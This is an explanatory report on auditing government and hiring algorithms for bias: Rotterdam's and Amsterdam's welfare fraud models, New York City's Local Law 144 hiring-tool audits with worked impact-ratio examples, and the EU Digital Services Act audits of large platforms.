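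Two years later, the Court carried out a broader but less detailed investigation. *Focus on AI in central government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024) reports that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, by their own account. For more than half of these systems, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, and they had published only 5% in the national Algorithm Register. The Court also found that they had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The privacy regulator warned the same year that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

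### Rotterdam's auditor and the pause

In April 2021 Rotterdam's own public auditor, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), which criticised a model that the city used to choose which welfare recipients to reinvestigate. The auditor could not trace how officials had settled ethical questions about the model, and recipients could not find out what part it had played in their selection. The model might also produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy for other characteristics. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

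The auditor's rules, published in the municipal gazette (Gemeenteblad, 2021), require the body under audit to say, normally within three weeks, which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects any others. Rotterdam accepted all six recommendations. The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) went further, asking the city council in a letter to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful.

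The consultancy Accenture, which helped build the model, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and the alderman Richard Moti had said there was "no bias in both the input and output", according to the Pulitzer Center. The city paused the model in 2021. An article by *WIRED* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, links the pause to the auditor's findings. The city has also said that it found bias in its own tests and could not remove it, even after changing its choice of variables four times.

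### How journalists tested the model

The auditor had warned that bias was possible. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports wanted to measure it, but they had no statutory right to the model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes nearly two years of freedom of information requests and negotiations. Rotterdam first released the source code for training the model, a list of variables and its own performance tests. In autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model. No other city gave the journalists this much, although they contacted dozens.

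Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The file containing the charts also included the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to keep it until they had published, because they considered the analysis in the public interest. An accidental disclosure is a weak basis for an audit right, and Feathers notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

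Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. It had 500 trees and 315 input variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked the recipients by score and investigated those at the top, an average of 1,000 a year. Investigators could check bank statements or visit homes, and people could lose their benefits over small errors.

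The journalists first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. They treated the highest-scoring 10% of records as high risk, as Rotterdam's own code did. This comparison could not show what caused a difference between groups, so they then made two copies of the data, with everyone set to male in one and female in the other. They left all other facts unchanged and ran both copies through the model. About 9.0% of the male copy and 11.3% of the female copy counted as high risk, which made women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

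In the first test, real women scored only 0.01 higher than real men on average, but in the second, changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02. Other facts in the records therefore offset about half of the effect of being a woman. Real parents were about 1.7 times as likely to be rated high risk as the average person in the data, but the factor was only 1.09 when the journalists changed every record to show one child. Other facts that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship, therefore added most of the difference.

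The model also gave higher scores to young people and to people with money problems. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor more than doubled their chance of being flagged. The effects could add up. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone was a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the opposite characteristics.

If young people did break the rules more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores. The journalists could not check this because Rotterdam, citing privacy, withheld which people in the data had broken the rules. There was still good reason to doubt young people's scores, because the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Rotterdam's own evaluation also found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud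 than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's results for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

Rotterdam could easily have discovered some of this earlier. Its code included a script that tested whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that officials could have spotted the bias even before using the model, by looking critically at the categories in its data. That would have exposed the language variables, but probably not how the penalty for women was partly offset, which the journalists discovered only by running the model.

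The model's structure made the investigation easier because experts could read its individual trees and the city could rank the variables by influence. Age had nearly three times as much influence as the next variable. The test with two copies would also work on a neural network that took the same 315 named facts as inputs. If a network read caseworkers' notes as free text, investigators would have to guess what to change, as with the CV-ranking network.

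Rotterdam accepted the findings and concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It told the journalists that it was redesigning the system to avoid any appearance of bias, but would not share details. In September 2023, after the privacy regulator voiced concern about a new version, the city's executive told councillors that it was not working on one (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023).

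### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, and tried to avoid the mistakes of other cities. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to investigate the application. In more than half of these investigations, the city found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more real errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint article by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city projected the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

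The city chose an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model learns the effect of each fact on the score, and sometimes of a few pairs of facts, then adds the effects together. Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, contributed to a score. Smart Check used 15 facts, including previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. Any score above 0.56 led to an investigation.

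Before the pilot, the city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and used the Court of Audit's framework. The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its criticism led the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent. The council had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead.

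### Choosing what counts as fair

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. The city therefore tested it for bias, but first had to decide what to measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model, which work out as follows for every 1,000 applicants in each group.

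| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Two of the three percentages were worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the other was worse for Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that city staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data to need investigating. When groups differ in this way, a model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the first percentage because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

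In 2022, the city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

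To correct the model, data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigating, they gave less weight to cases of people with non-Western nationalities and more to cases of people with Western nationalities. They reversed the weighting for people who had needed no investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often and appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, a gap the city had not examined.

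### The bias reversed in live use

In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, dates it from April to July. An investigator checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, and other employees made the final decision.

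This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

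The failure was partly due to the training data. More than half the cases in it had needed investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data overestimates the likelihood of problems, so a cut-off of 0.56, which the city could have raised, sends too many people to investigators.

Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed, even though everyone involved could read the model. Chance may have played a part. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of about 22%. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in seven. A longer pilot could have shown whether chance was responsible, but it would have subjected more people to investigations that might be unfair.

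Reading a model can show how it turns facts into a score, but not whether its mistakes fall evenly, which depends on who applies and what investigators find. Even the simplest rules can have unequal effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months without work, which could disadvantage women on maternity leave. Amsterdam had used the Fraud Scorecard, a simple points system that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, Dutch authorities scored hundreds of thousands of people with it over two decades, although its risk factors and weights had no sound basis.

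Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check. It complied at once with the journalists' request for the code and documents, and ran their tests on applicants' records that it could not legally share, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports sees this arrangement as a possible model for audits that protect privacy, but it requires auditors to trust the organisation they are auditing. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results because it could no longer recreate the split between training and test data. Smart Check's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use. It still lists fairer treatment and better selection than staff could achieve as advantages, and does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

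### Software or caseworkers

Some people who worked on Smart Check regret the decision to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. The city's leaders defended algorithms more broadly in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the regional auditor six weeks before the pilot's end became public. They opposed a ban and argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker. They also welcomed the auditor's finding that the city's rules for algorithms dealt adequately with 49 of 61 relevant risks.

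Critics object to the purpose of the model as well as to its errors. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that correcting bias against migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off. He also doubts that governments should use data about past behaviour to predict what people will do, and suggests looking instead for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the caseworkers' process discriminates, but does not see that as a reason to automate it.

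Berkers has the stronger point about the comparison, since stopping the model did not help the women and Dutch nationals whom caseworkers investigate needlessly. But Smart Check had not proved any better than the caseworkers, and screening could be made fairer without a model. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

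## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

Amsterdam's officials chose to test their welfare model for bias, but New York City has required employers to commission such tests since July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditors do not need to see the model, because they only have to count whom it favours. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

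### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in a 2023 rule. A computer must have at least helped to choose the inputs and their weights, so a points formula that a recruiter wrote by hand falls outside the law. The employer must also rely on the output in one of three ways:

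- It considers nothing else.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose two employers license the same neural network to score CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, a written test 30% and experience 30%. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. The second gives the score and the test 35% each and experience 30%, so it can use the network without an audit because the score doesn't outweigh the test.

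The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, just as large online platforms choose and pay their own auditors under EU law.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Posting the notice on the employer's jobs page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The law does not entitle rejected candidates to their score or a reason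 for it.

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects to move forward. The impact ratio compares this with the most successful group:

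impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not by itself determine whether an employer has broken discrimination law.

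Local Law 144 sets no passing score for bias audits. The city's rule illustrates how to calculate an impact ratio with a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The tool scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results would have to publish them but could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, though other laws might forbid it. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer may be liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless the tool is job-related and necessary, and no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

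Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a disadvantage that doesn't show in the broader figures, but some of the groups are tiny. In another of the city's invented examples, the ratio is 0.98 for women as a whole but 0.79 for Native American or Alaska Native women, because the tool selected 7 of 17. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out of the ratios a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's numbers and justify the exclusion.

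Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published audit shows a ratio of 1, or perfect equality. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

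The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks the right people, and a tool that selected applicants at random would usually score close to 1. The network that ranked job applicants in the earlier EU example missed 22% of the women whom recruiters wanted to see and 15% of the men. It ranked 1,440 of 6,000 men high (24%) and 848 of 4,000 women (21.2%). That gives an impact ratio of 0.88, which a New York audit would show as above the four-fifths threshold.

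### Applicants who don't state their sex or race

Auditors can count only the applicants whose group they know. The law requires them to report how many people they left out, but not to estimate how much difference those people could make. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), show how to do so. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the extreme cases are that all *x* belong to the group and that the tool selected either none or all of them:

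s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 30 more people of unknown sex had applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women. The men's rate stays at 50% throughout the table.

| Assumption about the 30 | Women selected | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 40 of 100 | 40.0% | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40 of 130 | 30.8% | 0.62 |
| All women, all selected | 70 of 130 | 53.8% | 1.08 |
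| Half women, none of them selected | 40 of 115 | 34.8% | 0.70 |
| Half women, all of them selected | 55 of 115 | 47.8% | 0.96 |

Although only 13% of the 230 applicants are of unknown sex, the result could range from a serious disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. The extremes are unlikely because the people who leave the question blank will rarely all be women. The range is narrower if we assume that they resemble the other applicants, as in the last two rows, but 0.8 is still well inside it.

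Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how the tool treated the people who gave no answer. Suppose it selected 12 of the 30. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate would be 52 of 130, or 40%, and the ratio would remain 0.8. But if the 12 selected were men and the 18 rejected were women, the ratio would be 0.61. The extra figure is therefore most useful when the auditor also knows something about who tends to leave the question blank.

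### What 116 audits contained

The city keeps no public register of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have disappeared if the researchers had not saved a copy. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year while a tool stays in use.

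Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, while the rest showed no clear pattern. Since one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for groups of a dozen people, a single low ratio may be due to chance. The 53% is a reason to examine these tools more closely, but it is not the share that discriminate.

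The city defines the impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Where the audits gave enough information, the researchers calculated the same bounds as in the table. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lower bound was below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Many tools that appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule might therefore violate it, and the published figures are not enough to tell which ones do.

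The law normally requires historical data from the tool's actual use, and 75% of the reports relied on it. Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports did so. The researchers could not identify the data source in the other 9%. The rule does not specify how to create test data. One auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator, and another used data that produced identical selection rates for every group, so neither audit could show much about how the tool treats real applicants.

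Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's version selected 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The auditor adds records from other employers, where the tool selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, so the first employer can post a ratio of 0.95. Employers do set up the same tool differently, for example by choosing their own cut-off score. The researchers often could not tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it.

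Some companies posted audit reports with identical results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to draw on some of the same calculations. The audits may have pooled data from several employers, which the rule permits, but a job seeker reading JetBlue's report could easily assume that it described JetBlue's applicants.

Some reports claimed more than their data could support. One auditor's report showed every result in green, meaning "clear", though it relied entirely on test data. Another auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

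### Employers that publish nothing

Audits that employers choose to publish are also likely to be the more flattering ones. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students, acting as job seekers, look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The researchers could not show that any employer had broken the law, even though these numbers look like widespread noncompliance. An employer with no visible audit or notice may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have hidden the report on an obscure page or sent the notice by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but cannot establish that any of the others do not. Of the two shops with the same CV network,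 the second would look the same online as a shop that read every CV by hand.

The definition makes the law easy for employers to avoid, and they have reasons to avoid it. A published ratio of 0.6 might attract the attention of federal regulators or help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties. A sensible lawyer might therefore advise a client with a poor result to reduce the score's official weight or keep the audit private. This may be why nearly all the published ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8.

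That finding seems to conflict with the later study, in which more than half of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The results differ partly because the earlier study counted individual ratios, while the later one counted audits. Gerchick and colleagues note that the earlier study covered 386 ratios from 13 distinct reports, and that 96% were above 0.8. The other 4% is about 15 ratios, enough for every report to have contained at least one.

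The law was supposed to lead applicants to avoid employers with unfair tools, which would push those employers to buy better ones. But applicants must first find the audits, and even those who do will rarely be able to compare a biased tool with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to measure their recruiters' bias. Amsterdam's comparison of its model with its caseworkers shows how useful such a measurement would be.

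### State auditors check the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, but many complaints could not reach it. The Comptroller's staff telephoned the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and operators misrouted 75% of the calls. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer, report Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts many of the bias audits, including the HireVue audits with identical results, and so has an interest in stricter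 enforcement.)

Even if the helpline worked perfectly, complaints would be a poor basis for enforcement, because a rejected candidate who never received a notice does not know there was a tool to complain about.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department had taken the 32 names from lists that university researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. All 32 companies had published something, so the review could not have caught an employer that used a covered tool without publishing anything.

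The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits every year, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to look for violators on its own initiative, to research why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

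The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that algorithmic decisions are one of his early priorities and that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise. That weakens the argument that the department lacks the resources to search for violators. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

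Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but the law would still have no pass mark and its definition would still be narrow. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists failing to have the audit done, post the summary, or give the notices as grounds for reporting an employer, but does not list a low ratio, such as 0.33.

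### Auditing a neural network by its results

Despite these faults, the basic calculation has an advantage over most ways of examining a neural network because it requires only a list of applicants, their groups and the tool's decisions. The calculation is the same for a simple formula and a network with billions of weights, and the vendor does not have to disclose its code or weights.

The investigator who examined the supermarket's hiring network had to guess which details in a CV might stand in for gender and test each one. A New York auditor can detect bias without identifying those details. If the network gives women lower scores because of a combination of words that nobody has thought of, it will select fewer women and their impact ratio will fall, even if names and gender have been removed from the CVs.

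But the ratio does not show what caused the gap. Suppose a company screens applicants with a network that selects 70% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% of applicants for office jobs, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for warehouse jobs | 60 | 40 |
| Selected for warehouse jobs | 42 | 28 |
| Applied for office jobs | 40 | 60 |
| Selected for office jobs | 8 | 12 |
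| Selected in total | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The impact ratio for women is 0.8, although the network treats men and women alike within each job. The gap arises because more women applied for the jobs that were harder to get. A second network that penalises career breaks might select the same numbers, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The two companies' published audits would be identical, but only the second company would have a reason to retrain its network.

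An auditor could distinguish these two cases with separate figures for each job. The law does not require them, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. If a gap remained within one job, an auditor would need to run the network on altered CVs, which requires black-box access. The journalists ran a similar test with Rotterdam's welfare records.

The law does not specify what access an auditor must have. Auditors interviewed for another study described serious difficulty getting even the data they needed. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could require companies to let auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, without seeing the model's weights. Other researchers have studied experimentally how far more data could make up for less access.

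Retraining a tool can also make its audit results outdated before the next annual audit. The rule does not require the summary to give a version number, so Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits.

### The city's list of its own tools

New York City also publishes a list of the algorithmic tools its own agencies use. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) covers 2025, when 19 agencies reported 86 tools, up from 55 the year before. Another 39 agencies took part and reported none.

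A tool belongs on the list only if it analyses data with machine learning or a similar method, helps to make decisions or carry out policy, and materially affects the public. Agencies report their own tools, so a report of zero tools is as hard to interpret as an employer's missing audit. The Department of Buildings, for example, may use no such software, or may have decided that its software does not meet all three conditions.

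The State Comptroller has also criticised this arrangement, describing the city's oversight of AI as "incomplete and ad hoc" in 2023. A follow-up report in August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out the earlier recommendations and still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Some of the city's risk assessments were voluntary, and the public had no formal process for raising concerns.

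The entries that do exist can be informative. The child welfare agency describes a model that predicts which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm within two years. Staff can give an extra review to only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and the agency uses the model to select them. According to the entry, reviewers do not see the scores, and the model plays no part in decisions about services for a family. The entry gives the size of the training set, about 815,000 records, but no error rates or results by race or sex. The city thus publishes less about this model's results for different groups than it requires employers to publish about a covered hiring tool.

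City laws passed in 2025 require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. That summer, City Hall said it had budgeted for six posts, but Route Fifty reported in September that there had been no further announcement about the office's work.

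## The EU's annual audits of large online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), auditors must decide whether a large online platform obeys the law, a much broader task than that of New York City's hiring-tool auditors, who follow a fixed formula. The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints about removed posts, explain how they recommend content, and assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or children. Much of this depends on recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. These systems often contain neural networks that companies keep retraining on new data.

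### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor may see

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of every platform and search engine that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* sets out the detailed rules.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. According to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), the auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules prevent a platform from paying for a particular opinion, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Few firms combine the required knowledge of technology, risk management and the DSA. The big accounting firms EY,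 Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which platforms published in late 2024.

The audit right is strong. Platforms must give auditors access to data, documents, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises, including those of subcontractors. Confidentiality rules must not interfere with the audit.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty, and must explain any failure to reach a conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

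Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform must respond to the recommendations within a month. It may reject them, but must give reasons and say how else it will comply. According to EUR-Lex, it must publish the audit report within three months. The Commission can use the findings when it enforces the law.

### A method made for stable controls

Nearly all the first auditors used ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than financial accounts. Its methods come from financial auditing. For example, if a company requires two managers to sign every payment above €10,000, an auditor can read the rule (inspection), ask the finance director how it works (inquiry), watch staff process a payment (observation) and put a payment through independently (re-performance). If the rule works when tested and nobody changes it, it will probably keep working.

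A video app's switch for turning off personalised recommendations is harder to check. The auditor can press the switch and see different videos, but if refreshing the page replaces 60% of the videos and pressing the switch replaces 65%, the page will look mostly new either way. The company may also have retrained the system by the following month, which could change the switch's effect. Finally, there is no written rule to check a learned ranking against.

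*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It examines several provisions, including Article 27(3), which requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking content to let users choose one and change their choice at any time. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) looks at how auditors checked recommender systems on these and other platforms. The table combines the two accounts.

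| Platform | Auditor | How the auditor checked users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and found that the choice influenced them |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Checked that users could easily find and change the option |
| Pinterest | EY | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the system's main parameters |
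| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the system to say whether the options had worked all year |
| X | FTI Consulting | Planned tests but lacked the resources to carry them out |

Chapman considers the YouTube check the most robust, but Solarova and colleagues point out that EY did not report how large the influence was. Even a switch that did nothing would have passed the Facebook check. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* gives a real example of a problem such a check can miss. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but did not save the user's choice, and EY's report did not mention this.

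KPMG, which audited TikTok, was the auditor most open about what it could not establish. Solarova and colleagues write that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones on evidence that was no better. Zornetta's table of first-round results conflicts with this account, because it lists no negative conclusions for TikTok. If admitting doubt does lead to worse results, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who claim to know more.

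Auditors also let platforms define the terms of the law. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Meta's audit interpreted this as referring to the user's stated age, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult and no violation is recorded. When the Commission consulted on the rules, the accounting firms had warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make reports harder to compare and could weaken auditors' independence.

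The audit reports do at least disclose some of the platforms' definitions. Holznagel learned from Facebook's report that the platform counts users as frequent offenders once they have posted clearly illegal content seven times in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours.

In their audit reports on YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn, three firms decline to give assurance about the platforms' algorithms. EY, for example, gives none on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". The EU's rules do not require auditors to exclude algorithms in this way. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rules' definition of a test includes experiments and checks of algorithms. Auditors must run tests only if they still have reasonable doubts after their other checks, but they are free to run them anyway. Holznagel argues that research, press reports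 and whistleblowers have given auditors ample reason to doubt that platforms assess the risks of recommender systems properly.

### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests like the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation of TikTok, in which automated accounts behave like users and record what the platform shows them. Auditors need only black-box access for these tests and can repeat them for weeks to see whether a setting keeps working as the system changes.

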